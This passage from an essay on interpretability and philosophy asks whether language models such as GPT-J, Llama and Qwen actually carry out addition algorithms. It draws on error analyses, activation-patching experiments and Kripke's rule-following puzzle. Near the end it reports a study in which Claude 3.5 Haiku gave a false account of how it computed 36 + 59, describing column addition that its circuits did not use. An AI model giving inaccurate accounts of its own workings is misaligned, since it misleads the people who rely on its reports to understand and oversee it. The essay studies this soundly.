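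Bie and colleagues tested this model on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They set p to match each language model's overall error rate, then compared where the first mistake occurred with the prediction that i close carries succeed before the first failure with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The fit was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several language models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

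Misalignment errors are also easier to explain if a model has a general way of adding. A wrong answer that matches the exact sum of two shifted numbers suggests that the model added correctly but misread the input. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a shorter group. This may be why it does better on lengths that are multiples of three.

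Some failures happen before any adding begins. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on sums written in a code where words stood for digits and symbols. For example, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". OpenAI's o1 sometimes answered such questions instead of doing the sum. This is a serious failure to follow instructions, but it isn't evidence about how o1 adds.

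A patchwork of rules should produce a different pattern of errors. A network might miss 36 + 59 but get 36 + 58 and 46 + 59 right, because the rules covering the first sum are weak. Its accuracy should also drop outside the range its rules cover, as GPT-J's seems to do for numbers above 100. A single error rate per step would not predict which new sums it will miss.

One model can show both patterns. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's carry mistakes cluster near the thresholds where the carry changes. The mistakes that a wrong carry would not explain were scattered more widely and followed no single path, so they probably have another cause.

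A procedure can also lack a step altogether, which puts every sum that needs the step at risk. This happens with long cascades in Quirke and Barez's network and with the middle digits in the multiplication network with standard training. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen3-32B was told to add column by column, each time removing a digit from both numbers and passing on a carry. The model removed the digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps, but its new carry was right in only 49.4 per cent. Always guessing the same value would have done about as well, so the carry step is missing rather than subject to occasional slips.

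Even so, Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent of 35-digit sums right with this prompt, compared with 26 per cent when asked for the answer directly. Steps with so many wrong carries can hardly have produced those correct answers, so the model must often have found them some other way. Neither its correct answers nor its written steps therefore show what method it used.

So making errors doesn't by itself show that a network has no algorithm, but some errors do limit which algorithm it can be said to have. Quirke and Barez's network has a method for sums in which no carry passes through more than one 9, but not for all five-digit sums. This restriction follows from how far ahead the network checks, so it wasn't invented afterwards to exclude the failures. Nobody has yet derived such a restriction from the mechanisms of GPT-J and Llama3-8B, so those who say these models have an algorithm can't say in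 advance which mistakes are slips.

Error patterns also can't rule out every patchwork. A patchwork with a separate rule for each column, all about equally unreliable, would fit the formula (1 − p)ⁿ as well as one noisy method. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that simple classifiers could decode the carries from the internal states of Olmo-3-7B, a language model, while it worked through sums in writing. But replacing those states with ones from a sum with the opposite carry did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 test pairs. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, or the model may not use the carries the way the schoolbook method does.

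## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

Dalton replaced the carry inside Olmo-3-7B because a network that adds in columns should give a different answer when its carry changes. This test is much harder to pass than one that requires only that someone can pair the network's states, step by step, with the states of the procedure. Philosophers found decades ago that almost any object passes the easier test.

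### Why matching states is not enough

Adding 36 and 59 in columns has about four states: the two numbers in their columns, a 5 with a carried 1, the finished 95, and a halt. A stone in the sun warms from 15 degrees to 16, 17 and 18. If we pair these temperatures with the four states in order, the stone has added 36 and 59, and under another pairing it has multiplied them.

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple type, under some pairing of the object's physical states with the program's states. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its moving molecules had the right structure. Both were arguing against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a wall runs every program, then running a particular program can't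 distinguish a mind from a wall, or a network that adds from one that looks up answers.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a pairing has to hold for states that did not occur as well as those that did. If the sum had been 36 + 52, column addition would have passed through the state "8, nothing carried", but the stone would have warmed exactly as before. The pairing therefore fits only one run of the procedure.

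Chalmers also saw that this condition alone is too weak. Suppose someone writes the two numbers on a notepad. The page looks different for every pair of numbers, so we can pair each possible page with whatever state column addition reaches on those numbers. This pairing covers every sum anyone could write down, but the notepad only records the question. Chalmers therefore required states to have parts. In column addition, the carry is one part, and the digits in the tens column are others. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts of the object must affect one another as the parts of the procedure do. No part of the notepad is a carry in this sense, because we could not change anything on it to alter the tens digit of an answer.

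### Swapping the carry

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's reply with the mathematics of cause and effect. They describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. For two numbers with the digits a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, column addition is the following model:

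- carry = 1 if a₀ + b₀ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise
- last digit = (a₀ + b₀) mod 10
- tens = a₁ + b₁ + carry
- answer = 10 × tens + last digit

To intervene on a variable is to ignore its rule, set its value by hand, and let everything that depends on it follow. In a network, the variables are the activations. To claim that the network carries out the algorithm, a researcher has to assign a group of units to each variable of the algorithm, with no unit in two groups, and give a rule that translates the activations of each group into a value. The claim is true if, for every intervention,

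translation of the altered network's run = run of the algorithm after the matching alteration

Researchers usually test this by replacing a group's activations with those it has on a different input. This is activation patching applied to one step of a particular algorithm.

In the 36 + 59 example, we can replace the state that supposedly holds the carry with the one from 31 + 52. Since 1 + 2 carries nothing, under the schoolbook method the tens digit becomes 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 and the last digit stays 5, so the answer should change from 95 to 85. If the replacement comes from 27 + 45, which does carry, the answer should stay 95.

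A residue number system with the moduli 7, 11 and 13 gives the same answers as column addition for every sum up to 1,000, but it has no carry to replace. It represents 95 as (4, 7, 4) and 83, the sum of 31 and 52, as (6, 6, 5). Replacing one of these remainders has effects that nobody would expect from column addition:

| Replaced in 36 + 59 by its value from 31 + 52 | New answer |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook method: the carry | 85 |
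| Schoolbook method: the last digit | 93 |
| Residues: the remainder for 7 | 524 |
| Residues: the remainder for 11 | 732 |
| Residues: the remainder for 13 | 18 |
| Residues: all three | 83 |

Replacing two remainders at a time gives 160, 447 or 655, so no combination gives 85. After the system has added the remainders, it no longer contains the carry in any form. 41 + 54 is also 95, so it leaves the same three remainders, but adding its units produces no carry.

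An intervention can distinguish two procedures only if it changes a step where they differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate near 92 with an exact last digit. If that digit were changed from 5 to 3, the closest match to the estimate would be 93, and the schoolbook method would also give 93 after the same change. An intervention would have to change the carry to tell the two methods apart.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to describe the network's state with different axes first. One of their examples is a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. It answers "yes" for a pair of identical shapes and a pair of identical faces. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find those two intermediate results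 in any group of neurons, but found them after rotating the axes of the network's state.

Allowing translations also lets in doubtful cases. Suppose a device looks up the tens digit of an answer in a table with an entry for every combination of the four digits. It also has a lamp that lights up whenever the units column carries, but the lamp doesn't affect anything else. We can translate the lamp as the carry (1 if on, 0 if off) and the tens digit minus the carry as the column total. For 36 + 59, the lamp is on and the tens digit is 9, so the carry is 1 and the column total is 8. To remove the carry and leave the column total at 8, we have to switch off the lamp and also change the tens digit to 8. The answer becomes 85, so the device passes the test although it never uses a carry. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same peculiarity, and grant that many people would deny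 that it carries out the algorithm.

### The search for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues reported a case very like the lamp. They looked for a carry signal in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit sums right. They ran the model on 27 + 64, which carries, and replaced the supposed carry signal with the one from 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model uses this signal to carry, its answer should change from 91 to 81.

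With rotations alone, they could not find a part of the state that reliably had this effect. They then allowed a slightly richer mapping, which rotates the whole state and afterwards mixes two of its coordinates. At layer 20, this mapping produced the predicted answer in at least 96.6 per cent of the test cases, which by the usual standard means they had found the carry.

Three further checks persuaded them that they hadn't found a carry the model used. They deleted the two coordinates from the model's state, and accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, although a model that relied on this carry should have failed on many sums. They also plotted the model's answers across the two coordinates. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and a direction at right angles to it moved the answer up or down by ten. Finally, they trained the same kind of mapping for carries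 worth each amount from 1 to 9, and all nine versions worked in at least 96.6 per cent of cases. Nobody thinks the model contains a carry worth 7, so the mapping's success with a carry worth 10 is poor evidence that the model contains that one.

The mathematics of the mapping explains how this can happen. Replacing one coordinate changes the state as follows:

new state = old state + (reading of the other sum − reading of this sum) × push

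Reading a state means measuring how far it lies along one direction, and pushing it means moving it along a direction. A rotation uses the same direction for both, but a more general linear mapping can read along one direction and push along another, just as the description of the device read the lamp and changed the tens digit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that such a mapping exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

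They don't conclude that Llama-3.1-8B has no carry. Networks can make up for deleted parts, and the model might store a carry in a way that no linear mapping can recover. But experiments by Feucht and colleagues suggest that the same model has already formed the sum by layer 20, which is another reason to think that the carry there was spurious.

Feucht and colleagues used rotations to look for three variables: the starting number or month, the amount to add, and the result. For example, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such replacements worked more than 95 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while replacing the result worked nearly every time. This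 MLP therefore takes in the two inputs separately and outputs their sum.

This is good evidence for a procedure with the steps "read two numbers, add them, convert the sum". It doesn't show how the model adds, because a stored table, a Clock or a collection of heuristics would all have two inputs and a sum. A coarser experiment by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) has the same limit. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, they exchanged the output of whole attention layers in GPT-NeoX-20B between sums such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93. Their results indicate which layers move the numbers to the position where the model outputs the answer.

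### Any algorithm in any network

The mappings in these experiments were simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a mapping can be as complicated as we like, provided that no two states translate into the same description. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.
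- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units and layers to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer still contains both numbers, a complicated enough mapping can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed by that point, including a carry. After the replacement, the mapping has to produce a state of the network that leads to the answer 85, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. In effect, the mapping does the column addition, and the network serves as Chalmers's notepad. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument.

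These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. An ideal residue system would violate the second one, because it doesn't preserve whether 95 came from 36 + 59 or from 41 + 54. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct, if we ignore the rounding of its numbers. GPT-J may well keep traces of 36 and 59 that it doesn't use again, and a powerful mapping could use them.

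The theorem proves that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it, so they also ran experiments. One used the task with two pairs of objects and a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear mappings, the match to the obvious algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With complicated mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. Even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, more than 80 per cent of the replacements gave the predicted answer.

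The other task used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one intermediate step, which determines the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet with complicated mappings, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. These models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so in practice the problem is worse than the theorem implies.

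On the task with pairs, the researchers also tried an odd algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. It failed, scoring about 50 per cent under every mapping, which is roughly what guessing would give. They suspect their mappings were still too small, since the network's state did seem to contain the first object.

### Many algorithms in one network

Simple mappings don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to search almost completely. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is the smallest case of modular addition, since 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2.

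In one of two searches, they looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly on their own and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

In the other search, they started from the algorithm. XOR can be computed, for example, as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that passed the replacement test at every intermediate step. They found groups that passed perfectly for both algorithms, and there were 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network.

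As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers of circuits and matches, probably because less of the network was unused, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

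Some of these explanations differ only in ways that don't matter. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and many of the circuits probably differ only by a neuron that contributes little. It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models, which learn thousands of tasks. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed a test meant to distinguish such algorithms.

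### What the replies cost

Most researchers respond by allowing only simple mappings, usually rotations or other linear ones. This makes sense because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the state before it, so the network can directly use whatever a weighted sum can extract. The experiments also partly support this restriction. In the model with 410 million parameters, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most complicated mapping scored almost perfectly from the start.

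A search limited to linear mappings would miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that memorise a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position. The limit can also be too loose, as the false carry in Llama-3.1-8B shows. It also rests on an assumption about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues admit that they find the linear results more convincing but cannot justify this formally.

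Another reply is to require that a match also hold for new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a complicated mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. We should expect this if the mapping had memorised the algorithm's answers without finding anything in the network. Geiger and colleagues also put most weight on whether a match holds for new cases. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and we think the child uses a general algorithm, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

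New sums of the same kind are not enough, however, because the false carry and the absurd carries worth 1 to 9 also worked on test sums that were not used to train the mapping. The new case has to differ in kind, as when Feucht and colleagues copied sums between plain arithmetic and questions about months, although they had located the sum in each separately. But someone has to decide which new cases matter, so whether a network carries out an algorithm would depend partly on what we want to predict.

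Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but that most of these facts explain nothing. This keeps the definition of implementation simple but makes it almost useless in the dispute about arithmetic. On their definition, GPT-J would implement the schoolbook method on any range of sums it always gets right, provided that it meets the theorem's other assumptions. People who deny that GPT-J adds in columns would have to say instead that column addition is a bad explanation of what it does.

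Another view is that several descriptions of a network can be true at once. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* against looking for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. Similarly, Williams and colleagues suggest judging a description of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

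This works well for descriptions at different levels, such as the Pizza and the numerical integration in Yip and colleagues' network. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level fixed, and their two algorithms differ about the same stage of the same computation. If two such descriptions predict the same result for every experiment, it may not matter which we choose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. If the descriptions predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run, at most one is right, and calling both true would only discourage people from running it.

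### Learned arithmetic under the test

The strongest cases are small networks. When Nanda and colleagues deleted five frequencies from the network that adds modulo 113, it did worse than guessing, whereas deleting the false carry from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The mapping was also simple in the small network, because weighted sums of its neurons were enough to recover the sine and cosine of the total angle.

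If a network uses the Clock, replacing one of its angles should also have effects that would be hard to explain otherwise. Suppose a Clock with frequencies 1 and 5 adds 17 and 9 modulo 23, which gives 3. A researcher then replaces its angle for frequency 1 with the one from 4 + 7, which gives 11, and leaves frequency 5 alone. The highest score now goes to 12, with 1.93 against 1.54 for the next candidate, although 12 is the answer to neither sum. A stored list of answers would give no reason to expect 12. The Pizza would also give 12, so telling it from the Clock would require intervening at the step that combines the two numbers.

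Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find that step in GPT-J. Until someone does, nobody can replace the step's result to test whether GPT-J carries out the Clock.

GPT-J's mistakes cause another difficulty. Strictly speaking, a network that gets some sums wrong implements a procedure that includes those mistakes, not the correct one. Geiger and colleagues point out that the correct procedure may still be the better explanation, for instance because it is simpler and predicts more. Using the wrong column or misreading a carry is an error only relative to a correct procedure, so we need an argument like this before we can say that a network did either. The argument is much stronger for a network that gets three sums in a million wrong than for one that gets every fifth sum wrong.

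Some networks do have a carry that passes the test, including the small ones Quirke and colleagues trained to add digit by digit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication network that develops an explicit state for the incoming carry when a space precedes each digit of the answer. The paper contrasts this network with large language models, whose training data never required them to carry systematically. The way a model reads and writes numbers may also matter. In Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, Wen and colleagues found that the states for the same output digit separate according to the incoming carry. Llama-3.1-8B can write 91 as a single token, so a carry between digits is less useful there.

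Finding a carry in a network's states doesn't show that the network uses it, because the carry could be present without affecting the output. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can read several features of a sum from the states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but warns that this doesn't prove the model relies on them.

Showing that a model has no algorithm is harder still. A failed replacement rules out only one procedure, under the kind of mapping the researchers tried and in the part of the model they examined. Nikankin and colleagues' case therefore has to rest on the heuristics they found, which also lead to predictions. If separate rules for ranges and last digits produce Llama3-8B's answers, copying the neurons for sums from 90 to 99 into 36 + 48 should move its answer from 84 towards 94.

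## Following a procedure without being able to state it

Some people would deny that GPT-J has an algorithm even if researchers found the step that combines the two numbers, altered it, and got exactly the answers that the Clock predicts. They hold that an algorithm has to be followed, as a pupil follows the instructions for column addition, and that a network only behaves in accord with one.

### Fitting a rule, carrying it out and being guided by it

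A system fits a rule if it gives the answers the rule prescribes. A list of 10,000 correct sums fits column addition for those sums, but a person who looks up an answer in it doesn't add anything.

For a system to carry out a rule, its parts have to go through the rule's steps, with each step producing the next. A mechanical adding machine does this when a wheel turns from 9 to 0 and pushes the wheel to its left forward by one. Researchers can test whether a network does this too by replacing the carry inside it and checking whether the later steps change accordingly.

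A rule guides people when they have grasped it and act as they do because of it. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes guidance as trying to act in accordance with a rule, or otherwise acting with sensitivity to what it requires. The philosopher Paul Boghossian adds that the rule must give the person a reason to act. A pupil who writes a small 1 above the tens column because 6 and 9 make more than ten meets this condition, but the adding machine doesn't.

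On a generous reading, "sensitive to its demands" might include networks. The network that adds modulo 113 has the weights it has because training penalised wrong remainders. But training penalised only wrong answers, whereas a teacher may also correct a pupil who gets the right total by the wrong steps. So the demands of addition shaped the network, but not those of the Clock, the angle-adding procedure it uses.

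The usual definitions of an algorithm describe the procedure but include little about what it takes for something to use it. Theorists who address this mostly require that the procedure be carried out. According to *Computational Implementation* (2016), a program encodes instructions "to which the computation must conform". Right answers are not enough to meet this requirement, because the instructions prescribe steps. But a machine can conform to them without understanding anything, and even Turing's clerk works by rote. Hill, who wants people to know the whole procedure in advance, comes closest to requiring that the procedure guide them.

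If having an algorithm requires being guided by it, then pocket calculators have no algorithm for addition either. Some people accept this. Their sense of "algorithm" would separate people from machines, and the Clock would fail their test for the same reason as a machine that carries in columns, so it would be irrelevant that the Clock's method is unhuman.

### Plus and quus

It is also unclear what guides a person. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument on this point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

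x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus agrees with plus on every sum you have ever done. If you meant quus by "plus", the answer that fits your past use of the word is 5, as it would be for 36 + 59.

Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact made it true that you meant addition. The sceptic lets you remember everything you ever did and know every fact about your own mind, so poor evidence can't explain a failure to find that fact. If you still can't find it, the sceptic concludes that it doesn't exist.

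The sceptic can challenge you even if you add in columns. You could plausibly reply that 68 + 57 involves nothing new, because it needs only 8 + 7 and 6 + 5, plus a carry. You have added both pairs of digits before, in 28 + 17 and 16 + 25, and the method is to treat every column alike. The sceptic can then ask what you meant by "alike". Perhaps you meant "as before, unless one of the numbers is 57 or more, and in that case write 5". You could explain "alike" with another rule, but the sceptic would reinterpret that rule too.

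Running 68 + 57 through a network shows what it outputs, but this doesn't answer the sceptic, who knew that you would say 125 and asked whether you *should* have, given what you meant. We can likewise ask whether 5 would have been a mistake by the network or the correct value of the function it computes. The puzzle applies equally to the pupil and the network, so it can't be a reason to grant an algorithm to one and deny it to the other.

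*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* treats a model's training data as its history of use and argues that success on any finite test can't establish that the model has acquired the rule. It also reports that models trained to add were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had seen, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, "as the plus/quus problem predicts".

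The first claim is right, but Kripke's puzzle doesn't predict the collapse. If the models had added correctly at every length tested, the sceptic could have replaced 57 with a number beyond those tests and asked the same question. The collapse is ordinary evidence that these models lacked a method for longer numbers.

### Dispositions

Many philosophers reply that you meant addition because you were disposed to answer with the sum. Even before anyone asked you to add 68 and 57, it was true that you would have said 125.

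Kripke objects that such dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you had taken them in, and quus could be redefined to differ from plus only on those. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there, and your disposition could likewise extend to sums you will never reach. Boghossian replies that the glass itself would not have to change to be on Alpha Centauri, whereas you would need something like a brain the size of the universe to do those sums. With a brain like that you might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that you have the ability to beat him now.

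Some ways of adding don't need a larger brain for larger numbers, so it helps to look at the mechanism. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) summarises a 1984 lecture in which Kripke made the related point that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of storage, can add but can't multiply. If the machine receives the digits column by column from the right, it only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1.

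Mohsenvand's small model works under these conditions. It receives two digits and a carry at each step, and nothing in them indicates whether they belong to 57 or to 57 million, so the model can't quadd. A longer sum changes the model's surroundings but not the model itself, which is what Boghossian required of the glass. The sceptic can still raise doubts about the outside program that presents the columns. GPT-J takes in a whole number at once, and whatever disposition it has to add doesn't extend to longer sums in this way.

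People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries when adding and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "plus", then Smith means some other function, for which 28 is the correct value, and has made no mistake.

Kruthoff turned a network into something like Smith by switching off the neurons that add the carried 1. From its answers alone, we couldn't tell whether this network was adding badly or computing Smith's function well. But inside the network, attention still works out where a carry belongs, even though nothing adds the 1. A procedure for Smith's function wouldn't need that step, so we have good reason to describe the network as a damaged adder.

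### Idealised conditions

Jared Warren (2020) tries to exclude mistakes by counting only the answers a person gives in normal situations, when nothing interferes with their thinking. On this view, you mean addition if you stably give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases when you are sober, rested and clear-headed.

This condition suits people better than networks. GPT-J is never tired or drunk. Warren also requires that an answer stay the same when rechecked, but GPT-J's wrong answers do so as reliably as its right ones.

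Critics of Warren argue that nobody can specify the normal conditions without assuming what those conditions are supposed to establish. If you meant quus, then answering 125 with a clear head would be a mistake, so a clear head rules out mistakes only if you meant plus. Kripke makes the same point about machines in his lecture. As Burgess explains, a machine malfunctions only if we regard it as running a particular program. A gadget that stops carrying is broken if we regard it as an adder, but it works correctly if we regard it as a machine for Smith's function. With an ordinary calculator, we rely on what its designers intended. We have no designer's stated intentions to rely on for the brain, so Kripke thinks we can't settle the matter for brains in this way.

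A trained network falls between the calculator and the brain. Developers trained the modulo-113 network to add, so they can call a wrong remainder an error. But they didn't intend it to use any particular procedure, so their intentions can't determine whether it runs the Clock algorithm with errors or a different algorithm correctly. GPT-J was trained to predict the next token, so its developers' intentions don't even single out addition as its task.

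Hardware errors are easier to identify because somebody intended the computer to run a particular file of weights. If a memory fault changes one of GPT-J's weights, the computer has malfunctioned because it is no longer running that file as written. If GPT-J answers 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59 with its weights intact, the computer has run the file correctly. The answer is then a slip only if a correct procedure is the better explanation of what the network does.

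Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem Kripke's argument poses. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends it to all physical computers and thinks we may never know what computers are unless someone answers it. If Buechner is right, the problem applies to pocket calculators as much as to GPT-J. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of computing a function can escape the objection without circularity.

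### The simplest mechanism

Plus is simpler than quus, which seems like a reason to interpret someone as adding rather than quadding. The philosopher David Lewis held that a good interpretation of someone assigns them the most natural meaning that fits the facts. On his view, someone who adds large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while someone who quadds them is doing something different, so quus is "worse by a disjunction".

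Kripke objects that you don't discover what you mean by weighing hypotheses about yourself; you know straight away that 125 is the answer that fits. The objection has little force for a network, because researchers do have to infer what it computes, and simplicity is one of their criteria. They can also look for the part that a quadding network would need, one that detects numbers of 57 or more and overrides the sum, and switch it off if they find it.

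However, the simplest mechanism doesn't always compute the simplest function. The residue number system with the moduli 7, 11 and 13 matches addition only on sums up to 1,000, so as a function on ordinary numbers it resembles quus. But it applies the same steps to every pair of numbers, without checking for large sums. If we go by the simplest mechanism, we should say that it adds modulo 1,001. An engineer who uses it only for sums up to 1,000 may say that it adds, and every answer it gives will be correct.

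None of these replies explains why a network *ought* to give the sum. Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that the standard lies outside the individual, in a community whose members check and correct each other's answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* observes that a speaker remains subject to this practice, while a finished model is tested only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. It also observes that the practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't show what produces them. So even if the community establishes that 95 is right, we still have to look inside the network to learn how it got that answer.

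### Where guidance gives out

Even people can't follow a procedure by consulting a stated rule at every step. Suppose a pupil reasons, "Whenever a column makes ten or more, carry 1. This column makes 15, so carry 1." To draw that conclusion, the pupil has to apply a rule of inference, "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". If applying this rule takes another inference, the pupil needs another rule for that inference, and so on without end, and never carries the 1.

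Boghossian, who put forward this regress, concludes that we may have to accept that we can't explain rule-following in other terms. Others deny that inferring means following a rule in this sense, a response Reiland finds more promising. All of them have to allow that at some point people act without consulting anything, as Wittgenstein described when he wrote, "I obey the rule blindly."

Hannah Ginsborg has tried to explain what still separates such a person from an automaton. On Ginsborg's view, people who continue a series also take each step to be correct in light of their earlier steps, even when they can't cite a rule. This is a kind of guidance that doesn't depend on being able to state anything. Critics reply that a sceptic could ask whether the person takes the step to be correct or "quorrect", and that a person with only a bare sense of being right is still acting blindly.

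Reiland's survey also distinguishes what people do intentionally, such as using a word, from what their minds do in the process, such as representing an object as a table. He argues that only the intentional acts have to be guided. A forward pass seems more like the processes by which we recognise a table than like a pupil deliberately carrying a digit. If so, we should expect it to lack guidance, and that lack is only weak evidence against the claim that it carries out a procedure.

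### Claude's explanation of its own sum

Unlike a calculator, a language model can be asked how it added two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the schoolbook method.

The researchers then traced how the model produced the 95 in this same conversation. They found the same features as for the bare sum, which combine an estimate with an exact last digit. So the model's description of its own forward pass was false.

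Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, whereas its circuits for addition arose as training adjusted the weights. People who explain a sum in writing usually describe carrying, so a good imitation does too. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match what the circuits do.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers traced how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation, so the model may have used some information about how it had added when it wrote the explanation. The evidence also comes from only one conversation about one sum.

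"How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it to a child by saying that 7 × 7 is 49 and another 7 makes 56. Claude's reply correctly justifies the answer 95, and a pupil could learn from it, so it is wrong only as a report of what the model did.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can make models' reports about their own computations true. It cites evidence that models' explanations are often plausible but don't describe what determined their decisions. It hypothesizes that a model has privileged access to its own internals, and can therefore learn to describe them better than explanation methods derived from other models can. The paper is about internal mechanisms in general, not arithmetic.

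Suppose such training succeeded, and Claude correctly reported an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5. Its addition circuits could be the same as before. If so, the training would have added only a description of them, and it would be strange to say that it had turned them into an algorithm.

### What people can report

Children sometimes use a method before they can report it. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave second graders problems like 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel and say 18. The shortcut is much faster, so the researchers could tell from the solution time which method a child used, and they compared that with the method the child reported after each problem.

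Siegler and Stern inferred from children's solution times when they were using the shortcut, and found that almost 90 per cent used it before they reported it. Among those who got suitable problems on every trial, 80 per cent reported it within five trials of first using it. These children can't have lacked the words to describe the shortcut, since they described it a few problems later.

These children could soon report the shortcut, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave no sign of becoming able to report its own method. That difference doesn't change what the children did in the early trials. A child who went home after the second quick answer had still used the shortcut, whether or not she would later have reported it.

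Adults' reports aren't fully reliable either. *Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001) examines the benefits and risks of using verbal reports to study arithmetic strategies. One risk is that the wording of the instructions can influence which strategies people say they used.

Reports can still be informative. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, 106 Dutch children solved simple multiplication problems and then described how. Their descriptions largely agreed with known patterns in speed, accuracy and errors. For example, a child who remembers 6 × 7 should answer faster than one who adds up six sevens, so a false report should show up in the response times.

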